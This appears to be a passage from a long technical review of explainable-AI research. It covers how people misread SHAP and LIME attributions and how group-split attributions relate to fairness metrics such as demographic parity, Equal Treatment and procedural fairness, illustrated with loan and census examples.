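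*Explanation Navigator* asked people the theorem's question, whether an applicant's score would go up or down if one figure rose and nothing else changed. The correct answer was that they couldn't tell from a SHAP chart, but four of the nine people interviewed worked out an answer anyway. One reasoned that features with negative contributions must have had low values and needed to increase. The rejected loan applicant could sensibly follow this advice for income, but following it for debt would mean borrowing more and badly hurting their chances.

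Interviewees often kept their mistaken readings even after seeing other explanations that contained the answer. Some thought that because two charts agreed, they must have read the first one correctly. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation did not reliably help either, because it didn't show them why their original reading was wrong.

The researchers then built a chatbot that did, and tested it online with 316 people. Participants saw either SHAP charts or curves showing how one person's score would change as a single feature varied. Some had only the explanation, others could also use a chatbot that pointed out what the explanation couldn't show, and the rest used the full Navigator, which also supplied an explanation that could answer their question. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. The right answer to six of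 them was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| Share of the six questions answered correctly | Explanation only | Chatbot that states limits | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP charts | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Single-feature curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

Among people with SHAP charts, accuracy on the questions that the chart could answer also rose, from 67.6% to 80.4% with the full Navigator. This suggests that the chatbots taught them to recognize which questions the chart could answer, not just to choose "cannot tell" more often. They still missed about a third of the chart's limits right after a conversation about them.

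People can also struggle with questions that an explanation does answer. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 200 people learn to predict a simulated AI's decisions from graphs with highlighting meant to show which part the AI had used. Participants practised on 20 graphs with feedback, then predicted 20 more without it. The researchers varied how much of the highlighting was correct. Predictions were less accurate when 70% or 55% was correct than when all of it was, but the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with fully correct highlighting, only some participants did well above chance, and some who predicted accurately described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used.

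### Whether explanations improve decisions

A loan officer may not need to understand the model if explanations still help them decide when to follow it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) analysed the choices of 283 people who each predicted whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a first prediction, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final prediction. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases (73%). One group saw only the suggestion, and three others also saw feature attributions as highlighting, a bar chart or text.

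Accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% across all four groups, including the one without explanations, so this gain doesn't show that explanations helped. People were still no more accurate than the AI alone. When the AI's answer differed from their first choice, they switched to it 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong.

Text explanations were persuasive whether or not the AI was right. Among people with no experience of AI, those who read them switched 77% of the time when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong. Many participants barely read the explanations. In 45% of cases they spent less than five seconds on them, and 87% missed an instruction the researchers had hidden in one. Spillner and colleagues looked for these patterns after collecting the data, and they ran the text and bar-chart groups in a later round with a different AI, so the comparison between formats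 is only suggestive.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, a 2026 experiment with explanations written by language models, also found no benefit from persuasion. Of the 80 people who saw only the AI's prediction, 24 (30%) were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar with neutral explanations and lower with persuasive ones.

Even when people make better decisions with attributions, they may not have learned anything about the model. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses an experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive texts with an AI's help. Highlighting words with LIME improved their decisions, but so did highlighting words at random. Without the random highlights for comparison, the researchers might have concluded that LIME helped people by showing them how the model worked.

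Information about when the AI tends to be wrong may be more useful. In *Beyond Predictions* (2025), people working without AI averaged 0.780 in a classification task, and those who saw only the AI's decisions averaged 0.790, which was not a significant improvement. Adding an explanation of the AI's confidence raised the average to 0.825, significantly above the average without AI.

People may also need to find out whether they were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed 74 studies from an earlier review. They compared the performance of people working with an AI to that of the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, and measured the difference in standard deviations.

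| Studies with explanations | Number of results | Average difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback on the correct answers | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Feedback on the correct answers | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to +0.48 |

The negative figure means that people and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, which was often the AI. It doesn't mean that people did worse with explanations than without them. The positive figure comes from few results, and its interval includes zero. No study varied feedback experimentally, so the studies that gave it may have differed in other ways. If feedback does matter, it is hard to provide in lending, because a loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays and never learns whether a rejected applicant would have.

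### Faults that attributions have revealed

Attributions have worked better for exposing faults in models. In the LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf was in snow and no husky was. They showed ten of its predictions, including two mistakes, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, 10 of the students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing LIME's explanations, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

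The researchers had planted an obvious fault, and no comparison group simply looked at the pictures again. But the change is large, and the students only had to notice that the model was using something it shouldn't, not work out how much the output would change with a little less snow. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) reports a similar use on models that learn without labelled examples. It traced their outputs back to the inputs and found that many were right for the wrong reasons.

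The impossibility theorems are consistent with these successes, because they establish only that attributions can mislead about some models in a rich class. A developer can also treat an attribution as a lead and check it, for example by editing the snow out of a photograph and running the classifier again. A developer who checks a false lead loses a few minutes, while an applicant who acts on one may spend a year saving money and get rejected again. Günther and colleagues likewise think that uninformative explanations may matter less in debugging than in legal or safety-critical settings.

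Changing the procedure can also make an inference from SHAP valid. Developers often average the absolute SHAP values of a feature over many people and drop the feature if the result is close to zero. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that a feature's SHAP value can be zero for every real case even though the model depends on it. This can happen because interventional SHAP uses the model's outputs for unrealistic combinations of features, and these can cancel the feature's real effect.

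Their remedy is to shuffle each column of the data separately before calculating the SHAP values, so one applicant's income may end up beside another's debt. They prove that if the average is close to zero on the shuffled data, removing the feature will have little effect on the model's predictions. A bank could use this to justify dropping a feature from its model, but not to tell a particular applicant what would happen if they earned more.

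## How attributions split by group relate to group fairness metrics

A regulator who wants to know why women score lower than men can also average signed attributions separately for each group. These segmented attributions divide the gap in mean scores exactly among the features, but they are less closely related to approval rates.

### Splitting a gap in mean scores

Suppose half of the bank's applicants are women, with an average income of 4.5 and an average debt of 2.5. The other half are men, with averages of 5.5 and 3.5, so the overall averages are still 5 and 3. Under the loan formula, a group's mean attribution to a feature is the feature's weight times the difference between the group's average and the overall average.

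| | Women | Men | Women minus men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean attribution to income | 6 × (4.5 − 5) = −3 | 6 × (5.5 − 5) = +3 | −6 |
| Mean attribution to debt | −4 × (2.5 − 3) = +2 | −4 × (3.5 − 3) = −2 | +4 |
| Sum | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| Mean score | 57 | 59 | −2 |

The last column adds up because each person's attributions sum to their score minus the baseline score. This stays true when we average over all women or all men, and the baseline score drops out when we subtract one average from the other:

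$$
\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid \text{women}] - \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid \text{men}] = \sum_j \bigl( \mathbb{E}[\phi_j \mid \text{women}] - \mathbb{E}[\phi_j \mid \text{men}] \bigr)
$$

The equation holds for any model, as long as both groups have the same baseline.

The split shows that the 2-point gap combines two larger differences. Women's lower incomes put them 6 points behind men, and their lower debts recover 4 of those points. The regulator could have worked this out from the loan formula without SHAP, so segmented attributions are more useful for models that nobody can read.

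### Lundberg's simulated lender

In the SHAP tutorial *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, Scott Lundberg tests attributions split by group on a simulated population of 10,000 people. Each person has four hidden qualities: income stability, income level, spending restraint and consistency. The simulation multiplies the four together, and the 40% of people with the lowest products default. Job history, reported income, credit inquiries and late payments give the lender only imperfect signs of these qualities. Sex has no effect on default, so if the model predicts different average risks for women and men, something must be wrong with the data or the model.

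The model is additive because it is an ensemble of 500 trees that each use a single feature. Lundberg measures its predictions in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of default) and introduces errors that affect only the women's records.

| Error in women's records | Gap in mean predicted risk | Features with a gap in mean attribution |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | None |
| Incomes too low | Women look riskier | Reported income |
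| Too few late payments | Women look safer | Late payments |
| Too few defaults | None | None |
| Too few defaults, and the model also sees purchases of brand X | Women look safer | Brand X purchases |
| Too few defaults and job histories too short, with brand X | None measurable | Brand X purchases and job history, in opposite directions |
| The same errors, with sex as another input | Women look safer | Sex and job history, in opposite directions |

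In the rows with too few defaults, the training data record about 30% of women as defaulters instead of 40%. This alone has no visible effect, because none of the four features differs between women and men, so the model can't give women lower risks. The score for brand X purchases is unrelated to repayment but tends to be higher for women, so the model uses it to reproduce the error. Someone who checked the lender before it added brand X would have found nothing wrong by either measure, even though the default records were already biased.

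Attributions split by group add the most to group fairness metrics when two errors offset each other. Women's average predicted risk then looks right, but women who don't buy brand X get a worse credit score than they should, because their short job histories count against them and they have no brand X purchases to offset that.

Lundberg adds sex as an input to separate errors in the default records from errors in the features. The entire gap previously attributed to brand X is now attributed to sex, while the gap attributed to job history does not change. The SHAP tutorial concludes that biased default records caused the brand X gap and biased job histories caused the job history gap.

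This test can mislead. Suppose the bank records repayments accurately but understates every woman's income by $10,000. A model with sex as an input can learn to add 6 points for women, which exactly corrects the error. The gaps in mean attribution are then −6 for income and +6 for sex, and an analyst who followed Lundberg's rule would wrongly blame the repayment records. In the simulation, too, part of the gap for sex probably makes up for the women's short job histories.

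Lundberg stresses another limit. If the lender has misreported women's incomes, it should correct the records, which would make the model more accurate and reduce the gap. If women really do earn less, there is nothing to correct, and the lender has to decide how to treat a real difference in risk. Segmented attributions point to income in both cases, so the regulator would still need the payslips. (The simulation's code includes a setting for truly lower incomes, but none of the seven scenarios uses it.)

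### Gaps that cancel

Equal and opposite gaps in mean attribution between two groups can cancel out, leaving no gap in their mean scores. Suppose a score is *x*₁ + *x*₂, and two groups of equal size have average inputs of (2, −2) and (−2, 2). With the overall average of (0, 0) as the baseline, the gaps in mean attribution are 4 for *x*₁ and −4 for *x*₂, so the gap in mean scores is 0.

*Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which two groups have the same distribution of scores, not just the same mean. Each person's score is the sum of two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂. In one group, *x*₁ is a random quantity between −3 and −1, and *x*₂ is a random quantity that varies around 2. In the other group, the two are swapped. Any pass mark approves the same share of each group, so demographic parity holds in full, even though the attributions differ greatly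 between the groups.

Antonio Ferrara, one of the paper's authors, writes in a doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), that people in such cases face "distinct, biased decision logic" depending on their group. That is too strong for this example, because the model adds *x*₁ and *x*₂ for everybody. The groups get the same scores from different inputs. Whether anyone has a complaint depends on what those inputs are. Few people would object if lower debts made up for lower incomes, but in Lundberg's simulation both offsetting gaps came from errors.

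### The choice of baseline

An analyst can make every gap in mean attribution disappear by measuring women against the average woman and men against the average man. The women's mean attribution to income becomes 6 × (4.5 − 4.5) = 0, and the other means in the loan table also become 0. The women still score 2 points less than the men on average, but the difference is now between the two baselines, 57 and 59. This happens with any model, because a feature's SHAP values average zero over the population that serves as the baseline.

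Separate baselines are right for explaining why one woman scored lower than other women, but useless for comparing women with men. Mougan and colleagues in effect use separate baselines in their cancellation example, where they subtract each group's own mean. Their attributions therefore average zero in both groups and differ only in the shape of their distributions. A shared baseline would have given the gaps of 4 and −4.

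If features interact, the choice of a shared baseline can also affect whether attributions differ between groups. Suppose the score is *x*₁ × *x*₂, everyone in one group has inputs of (2, 1), and everyone in the other has (1, 2), so everyone scores 2. With a baseline of (0, 0), every attribution is 1 and there are no gaps. With a baseline of (1, 1), *x*₁ gets 1 in the first group and 0 in the second, and *x*₂ gets the reverse, which gives offsetting gaps of 1 and −1.

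### Averages and pass marks

Applicants care about approvals, and groups with equal mean scores can have different approval rates. If two people in one group score 0.4 and 0.6, and two people in another each score 0.5, both groups average 0.5. With a pass mark of 0.55, half of the first group passes and nobody in the second does. The gaps between the groups' mean attributions add up to 0, so they can't account for the difference in approval rates.

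Log-odds cause a similar problem. Two people with log-odds of default of 0 and 4 have the same average log-odds as two people who are both at 2, but the average probability of default is about 74% for the first pair and 88% for the second. A lender could therefore find no gap between two groups on Lundberg's log-odds scale and a large gap in their predicted default rates.

The bank can avoid both problems by applying SHAP to the decision instead of the score, with 1 for an approval and 0 for a rejection. The gaps in mean attribution then add up to the difference in approval rates. If the bank averages only over people who repaid, the gaps add up to the difference in approval rates among those people, which equal opportunity requires to be zero. The bank can't derive these attributions from the ones for the score, so it has to calculate them separately, and for some models this is much harder.

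### Zero attribution to sex

Mougan and colleagues prove that if a linear model has sex among its inputs and all the inputs are independent, its attributions to sex are all zero exactly when demographic parity holds. In that case, one can test for demographic parity by checking whether the model gives sex any attribution at all.

The result fails when features depend on each other, as applicants' features nearly always do. To adapt one of their examples, suppose a bank's score is 58 + *x*, where *x* is equally often −2, −1, 1 or 2. People with −1 or 1 belong to the first group, and people with −2 or 2 belong to the second. The model doesn't use group membership, so interventional SHAP gives it zero. Conditional SHAP also gives it zero here, because *x* averages 0 in both groups, so knowing someone's group doesn't change their expected score. Yet with a pass mark of 60, the bank approves none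 of the first group and half of the second.

Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020) show in *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning* that a model's attribution to sex can fall to zero while the gap between men and women barely changes. They trained a model on US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, then retrained it with a penalty for letting sex influence the output. The attribution to sex fell to zero, but the gap fell only from 0.193 to 0.184, and the two models gave the same prediction for more than 98% of people in the test data. The attributions to marital status and family relationship rose because the retrained model used them as proxies for sex.

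An auditor can also fit a second model to the lender's scores, with sex among its inputs. *Fairness by Explicability and Adversarial SHAP Learning* (Hickey, Di Stefano and Vasileiou, 2020), from the credit-reporting company Experian, proposes comparing the mean attribution to sex between groups in this second model. If the second model is a straight-line fit with sex as its only input, the difference in attributions equals the gap in mean scores, even if the lender's model uses proxies for sex. If the auditor adds marital status as an input, some of the gap may be attributed to that instead. Hickey and colleagues say that a model can pass their test and still be unfair by statistical measures.

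Dutta, Venkatesh and Grover (2022) extend the problem of the two income records from scores to disparities in *Quantifying Feature Contributions to Overall Disparity Using Information Theory*. In their example, a university looks at only one of two identical grades, and both grades carry information about a student's group. If we measure contributions to the disparity by changing the inputs, only the grade the university uses receives credit. If we instead measure how much information about the group each grade shares with the decision, both grades receive equal credit.

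Dutta and colleagues intend the information measure for cases where nobody can run the model with changed inputs, such as when an admissions committee makes the final decision. They call the result a "potential" contribution because, without access to the decision process, nobody can check whether changing the feature would change the disparity.

Despite these exceptions, the two kinds of measure often agree on real data. *Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations* (2023) describes a search for subgroups whose attributions to some feature are unusually high or low. These subgroups also tended to have significant disparities in standard fairness metrics, though the disparities did not always disadvantage them. Subgroups chosen for their extreme false positive rates also had large attribution disparities, but these were smaller than the ones the direct search found.

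### Equal Treatment: comparing whole explanations

Cancellation led Mougan and colleagues to propose a stricter criterion than demographic parity. A model satisfies Equal Treatment if the attributions are statistically independent of the protected attribute:

$$
\mathcal{S}(f, X) \perp Z
$$

Here 𝒮(*f*, *X*) is the whole list of a person's attributions and *Z* is their group. The list must have the same distribution in every group, including how its entries vary together.

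Comparing one feature at a time isn't enough, as another of their examples shows. Let the score be *x*₁ − *x*₂, where each input is 0 or 1 with equal chance. The first group is everyone whose two inputs are equal, and the second is everyone whose inputs differ. Each feature's attributions have the same distribution in both groups, so Lundberg's method shows no gap. But everyone in the first group scores 0, while people in the second score 1 or −1. A pass mark of 0.5 would again approve half of one group, here the second, and none of the other.

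Equal Treatment implies demographic parity because a person's score is the sum of their attributions plus a baseline score that is the same for everybody. If the list of attributions has the same distribution in both groups, so does the score. Demographic parity doesn't imply Equal Treatment, because in the cancellation example the scores have the same distribution in both groups but the attributions don't.

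Mougan and colleagues test a model by training a classifier, the "Equal Treatment Inspector", to predict people's group from their attributions. They then measure the classifier's AUC on people outside its training data. The AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Under Equal Treatment the expected AUC is 0.5, so a result clearly above 0.5 is evidence of a violation.

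An AUC of 0.5 is weaker evidence that Equal Treatment holds, because the classifier may be too simple to detect a difference. The main experiments used logistic regression, which weights the attributions and adds them up. In the example with two inputs of 0 or 1, its AUC is 0.5 whatever the weights, although a small decision tree could identify everyone's group perfectly. So logistic regression would miss the case that Mougan and colleagues use against Lundberg's method.

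In simulations where one input was correlated with group membership, the test responded to group differences in what the model used, not to every difference in the data. The AUC rose with the correlation when the outcome depended on that input, but stayed near 0.5 when it didn't, even though a classifier given the raw inputs could still tell the groups apart.

Carlos Mougan Navarro, the paper's first author, gives detailed results for census data in a thesis. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, compared pairs of racial groups:

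| Groups compared | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Asian and Other | 0.795 | 0.790–0.800 |
| White and Other | 0.735 | 0.731–0.739 |
| White and Black | 0.620 | 0.612–0.627 |
| Black and Mixed | 0.598 | 0.586–0.610 |
| Randomly assigned groups | 0.501 | 0.494–0.507 |

In the original paper, the AUCs were higher for attributions than for the model's predictions alone. This is largely expected, since a person's attributions determine the prediction and contain further information. The higher AUCs therefore don't measure how much unfairness demographic parity overlooks. The classifier's weights were more informative, because they showed that education was a strong proxy for race and working hours a weak one.

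Equal Treatment has a practical advantage over equal opportunity. As Mougan Navarro points out, the bank can test it without knowing which rejected applicants would have repaid.

The name "Equal Treatment" is harder to defend. Mougan and colleagues illustrate it with anonymous peer review, in which an author's country should not affect the verdict on a paper. Suppose German papers tend to have stronger proofs and British papers clearer writing, and the reviewers weigh each quality the same way for every author. The attributions then differ between the countries and Equal Treatment fails, even though the reviewers apply one rule and don't know where anyone comes from.

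A model can also satisfy Equal Treatment while treating people differently. Suppose a bank ranks women's incomes among women and men's among men, and feeds only the rank into its model. Ranks have the same distribution in both groups, so the attributions do too, and Equal Treatment holds. But a woman and a man with the same income can get different scores because of their sex. Equal Treatment is stricter than demographic parity, but it differs from requiring the same rule for everyone.

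### Attributing the metric itself

Instead of explaining scores and then comparing groups, one can treat the gap between groups as the quantity to explain. Begley and colleagues do this by giving each person's output a sign and a weight that depend on their group:

$$
g_a(x) = f(x) \cdot \frac{(-1)^a}{p(a)}
$$

where *a* is 0 for one group and 1 for the other, and *p*(*a*) is the group's share of the population. The average of *g* over everyone is the mean output of one group minus that of the other. They calculate Shapley values for *g* and average them, which gives each feature's contribution to the gap.

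For demographic parity, this gives the same numbers as segmented attributions. A person's sign and weight stay fixed while the calculation switches features on and off, so each person's Shapley values for *g* are their ordinary ones multiplied by a constant. If half the applicants are women, the constant is 2 for women and −2 for men. Averaging over everyone gives the women's mean attribution minus the men's, which for the loan formula is −6 for income and +4 for debt, as before.

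The method has the same difficulty with pass marks, because Begley and colleagues apply it to predicted probabilities. The contributions therefore add up to the gap in mean probabilities. This equals the gap in approval rates only if the lender approves people at random, so that someone with a probability of 0.6 has a 60% chance of a loan. For the people scoring 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, the gap in mean probabilities is still 0.

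The approach is more useful for comparing a feature's contribution to the gap with its contribution to accuracy. In the census model, marital status contributed the most to accuracy and was also a major contributor to the gap between men and women. A developer who wanted to remove it would have to weigh these two contributions against each other.

Begley and colleagues also trained a correction that brought the model close to demographic parity. The corrected model's attributions show that marital status and some other features still produced a gap, while sex and family relationship produced an almost equal gap in the opposite direction. The two gaps nearly cancelled, and Equal Treatment forbids reaching parity this way.

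### Groups first, then features

The "Shapley meets Rawls" framework of Amri-Jouidel and colleagues can explain gaps in several fairness metrics, including true positive rates, by applying the Shapley value twice. The first stage treats the groups as the players. For two groups, the difference between their Shapley values is the difference in the chosen metric divided by the value a random classifier would achieve, so this stage just restates the fairness metric. The second stage divides each group's value among the features by measuring how the metric changes as features are added to the classifier's inputs.

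They tried this on the same census dataset with a four-feature classifier. The metric was the true positive rate, here the share of high earners the classifier identified. A random classifier would identify half of them. The Shapley values were 1.047 for men and 0.565 for women, a difference of 0.482. Multiplying this difference by the random classifier's rate of one half gives a gap in true positive rates of about 24 percentage points. Given the numbers of high earners in the test data, the classifier must have identified about 84% of the men and 60% of the women.

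| Feature | Men | Women | Difference | Difference under the Equal Surplus rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.424 | −0.006 | 0.430 | 0.817 |
| Weekly hours | 0.257 | −0.023 | 0.281 | 0.218 |
| Education | 0.181 | 0.114 | 0.067 | −0.152 |
| Marital status | 0.185 | 0.481 | −0.296 | −0.402 |

Age and working hours widened the gap, and marital status narrowed it. The figures for each group matter too. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues note that if a feature raises both groups' rates but raises the men's more, reducing its influence narrows the gap by making both groups worse off. Education may be such a feature, though the difference between the groups is not statistically significant. If a feature helps men and harms women, reducing its influence lowers the men's rate and raises the women's.

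The last column divides the total by another rule, Equal Surplus, which gives each feature what it achieves alone and splits the remainder equally. This rule nearly doubles the contribution of age and changes the sign for education, although education is not significant under either rule. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues compare five such rules and take a majority vote, which finds significant differences for age, hours and marital status. The vote reduces the risk that a conclusion depends on a single rule, but it can't show that any of the rules measures what a regulator wants to know.

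Marital status narrows the gap in this analysis, but Begley and colleagues found that it widened the gap in theirs. The two results can both be right, because Begley's team explained a difference in predictions between all men and all women, while the later paper explained a difference among only those who really had high incomes. The two models also used different features, so the change of metric may not be the only reason the results differ. A claim that marital status "causes unfairness" in the census data is therefore incomplete without the metric and the model.

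Amri-Jouidel and colleagues then applied a standard correction for equalized odds. The difference between the groups' Shapley values fell from 0.482 to 0.047 and was no longer significant, and the differences for all four features became small. The overall share of high earners that the classifier found also fell, from about 81% to 68%. Based on the published figures, that share must have risen from about 60% to 66% for women and dropped from about 84% to 69% for men, so most of the improvement in fairness came from missing more high-earning men.

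## What a fairness audit can conclude from explanations

No attribution can show whether missing more high-earning men was an acceptable way to narrow the gap in the census data. Someone who audits a model for fairness has three questions to answer, and each needs different evidence:

1. Is there a gap between groups? The auditor needs to know people's groups and the model's decisions, plus the true outcomes for metrics such as equal opportunity. Nobody has to explain the model.
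2. Which inputs carry the gap? The auditor needs the model itself, or attributions with a stated baseline.
3. Is the gap justified? The auditor needs facts about the data, such as whether the records are accurate, and a moral or legal standard.

### Gaps and chance

The bank approved 40 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men, a gap of 20 percentage points. If these applicants are a random sample of the people the bank will serve, a rough 95% interval for the gap runs from 6 to 34 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With the same rates but only 10 women and 10 men, the interval would run from 23 points in women's favour to 63 points in men's.

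Ferrara criticises audits that compare every gap with the same fixed threshold, because they raise false alarms about small groups, such as people of the same race, sex and age band, and miss real gaps in large ones. Ferrara proposes a statistical test that also gives the smallest gap it could detect in a group of a given size.

An auditor who finds no gap needs that figure. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit procedure for clinical risk models that its developers tried on simulated data, warns that a non-significant result looks the same whether there is no disparity or the smallest group is too small to reveal one. An auditor who tests the wrong columns of the data will also report no disparity, even if the model is unfair.

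### Seven claims about explanations and fairness

Many researchers expect explanations to help with all three questions. Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, sorted the claims in 175 articles into seven kinds and collected the objections to each. They use "formal" fairness to mean fairness according to a mathematical criterion.

| Explanations are supposed to | Main objection |
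|---|---|
| Help achieve fairness of some unspecified kind | Fairness has several conflicting meanings, and people can understand a model fully and still find it unfair |
| Let people report on formal fairness | A model can give sex a low attribution and still fail a group fairness metric |
| Let people find the sources of unfairness | The answer depends on a definition of unfairness that researchers often leave unstated |
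| Let people reduce unfairness | Removing the influence of sex leaves proxies in place and can make predictions worse for some groups |
| Inform people's judgments of fairness | Explanations can mislead, and an auditor who cares only about outcomes may not need them |
| Make people see a system as fairer | People may come to trust a system that treats them unfairly |
| Let people apply their own ideas of fairness | Popular methods show whether a model uses sex, which is an unreliable sign of fair outcomes |

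A low attribution to sex is neither sufficient nor necessary for parity. In Begley and colleagues' census model, the attribution to sex fell to zero, but the gap barely changed. The loan formula gives women an average score of 57 and men 59. If the bank added 2 points to every woman's score, the averages would be equal, but sex would then have a nonzero attribution.

Deck and colleagues object that researchers who look for the sources of unfairness build a definition of it into their method without defending it. Some see discrimination only when two people who differ only in sex get different results. By that standard the loan formula is not unfair, although segmented attributions trace a 6-point disadvantage for women to income. Later results add a practical difficulty, because two features of nearly equal importance can swap ranks when the bank retrains its model.

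The fourth claim is the riskiest to act on, because the same figure can mean different things in different groups. Deck and colleagues give the example of standardised tests, where students with money can pay for training and resit the exam. A model that takes a student's group as an input can adjust for this. Likewise, if a lender's model adds points for women to make up for understated incomes, a developer who stops it from using sex as a factor also removes that correction.

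Researchers have done more work on training models to reason fairly since Deck and colleagues searched for articles in September 2022. *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* (2025) compares this with training for fair outcomes. Training for fair reasoning reduced bias that the decision process had introduced or amplified, and it also improved outcome metrics. Training on outcome metrics made the model favour the disadvantaged group to offset the data's bias towards the other group.

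*Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026) adds a penalty during training for attributions that differ between groups. On four benchmark datasets, this greatly reduced the differences while accuracy remained competitive. But the penalty doesn't only punish unequal rules. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, give its form for a linear model:

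$$
\sum_j w_j^2 \,(b_{j,1} - b_{j,0})^2
$$

Here *w<sub>j</sub>* is the weight on feature *j*, and *b*<sub>*j*,1</sub> and *b*<sub>*j*,0</sub> are the feature's averages in the two groups among people with the same true outcome. If women who repay average one unit less income and one unit less debt than men who repay, the penalty on the loan formula for repayers is 6² + 4² = 52. The bank can lower this penalty only by giving less weight to income or debt. That might be good policy, but it would not make the rule more consistent, because the formula already applies the same rule to everybody.

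### Equal outcomes from different reasoning

Most of these objections are aimed at people who infer fair outcomes from explanations. Inferring fair reasoning from outcomes is also a mistake. Suppose a second bank scores men with the usual formula and women with this one:

score = 40 + 7 × income − 7 × debt

So far the bank has had only two types of applicant, each as common among women as among men. The first type has an income of 6 and a debt of 2, and scores 68 under both formulas. The second has an income of 4 and a debt of 5, and fails under both formulas, with a score of 44 for men and 33 for women. If women and men of the same type repay equally often, every group fairness metric based on the bank's decisions is equal for both sexes. Then a woman with an income of 6 and a debt of 4 applies. She scores 54 and the bank rejects her, although a man with the same figures would score 60 and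 get the loan.

Explanations could have warned the regulator before she applied. Among applicants of the first type, debt cost each woman 14 points and each man 8. Popoola and Sheppard call this procedural bias, and they define a fair explanation by an invariance condition:

$$
P(E(X) \in \cdot \mid X_{\text{rel}} = x, A = a) = P(E(X) \in \cdot \mid X_{\text{rel}} = x, A = b)
$$

Among people with the same task-relevant features, *X*<sub>rel</sub>, the distribution of explanations, *E*(*X*), must not depend on a person's group, *A*. The second bank violates this condition, and the first bank's formula appears to satisfy it.

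Whether the first bank satisfies it depends on what counts as relevant. Popoola and Sheppard exclude the protected attribute and its proxies from the relevant features. If income is relevant, the auditor compares women and men with the same income and debt. They get the same explanation, so the formula passes. If income is a proxy for sex, the auditor must compare women and men with the same debt, and women's lower incomes will give them lower attributions to income, so the formula fails. The auditor therefore has to decide whether using income is justified before running the test, although the test was meant to help decide that.

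Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning*, turned a similar idea into a statistical test. They pick 50 people at random from each group and pair each with the most similar person in the other group. Then they calculate SHAP values for all 100 pairs and test whether the two sets of explanations have different distributions. A model can fail Equal Treatment just because the groups have different incomes, and comparing similar people avoids this weakness.

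They tried the test on one artificial and eight real datasets. Models they built to be unfair, with sex or race pushing scores in opposite directions for the two groups, had p-values at or near 0. Models that used only features weakly correlated with the protected attribute mostly had p-values near 1. One of these, trained on the Dutch dataset of 60,420 people, had a p-value of 1.000, but its rates of favourable predictions for women and men still differed by 14 percentage points, so a model can pass this test of its reasoning and still have unequal outcomes.

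A p-value of 1.000 means that the test found no sign of a difference. A test with more pairs might find one, so the result doesn't show that the reasoning is perfectly fair. Deck and colleagues add that fair procedure involves more than treating similar people alike. They cite a list by the psychologist Gerald Leventhal that includes accuracy and the chance to have errors corrected. An applicant who can't get a wrong income figure changed has a complaint about procedure that matched explanations would not reveal.

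### Whether explanations can certify fair reasoning

Popoola and Sheppard go further and call post-hoc methods "structurally incapable of certifying procedural fairness." They say the limit comes from having access only to a model's inputs and outputs, so a better algorithm could not remove it. Neither of their two arguments establishes a claim that strong.

The first is a proposition, with a sketched proof, that for any post-hoc method of this kind, some fair model and some unfair model get the same explanations. But Popoola and Sheppard define fairness in terms of explanations, so two models that give every person the same explanation either both satisfy the definition or both violate it. The proposition needs another standard of fairness, and their survey doesn't supply one. The proof also relies on an audited party's ability to make explanations look fair when the model is not. That is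 a good reason for a regulator not to rely on explanations alone, but it doesn't show that explanations fail when the bank is honest. Popoola and Sheppard themselves describe the earlier work behind the proof as specific constructions, not a universal theorem.

Their second, causal argument is that to detect unfair reasoning, an auditor must know what a person's explanation would have been if the person had belonged to another group, but each person appears in the data as a member of only one group. A regulator with access to the second bank's model, however, can enter "male" for a female applicant, leave everything else unchanged and run the model again. This answers the question about the bank's calculation without any causal assumptions. The invariance condition doesn't require any either, as long as the data include women and men with the same relevant features.

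If the regulator asks what income and debt a woman would have had as a man, answering requires causal assumptions. Some philosophers doubt that this question makes sense. Deck and colleagues cite Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, who argue that many of the supposed effects of sex are part of what sex means in society.

A weaker version of the claim holds even for honest banks. Suppose a bank uses the straight line from the earlier example for men's income and the curve with a dip for women's. A man and a woman with incomes of 4 both get attributions of −6 for income and 0 for sex, yet a small raise would help him and hurt her. The regulator would notice the difference if it also tested people with incomes of 4.3. Matching attributions are evidence about the people tested. To conclude more, an auditor has to test more inputs or know something about the form of the model.

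Popoola and Sheppard propose an audit in six steps:

1. Calculate the usual outcome metrics.
2. Compare the distributions of explanations between groups, for example with Wang and colleagues' test.
3. Change each person's protected attribute and see whether the explanation changes.
4. Compare how much people in each group would have to change to get a better decision.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on later data.
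6. Test whether people from the affected groups understand the explanations and know how to contest a decision.

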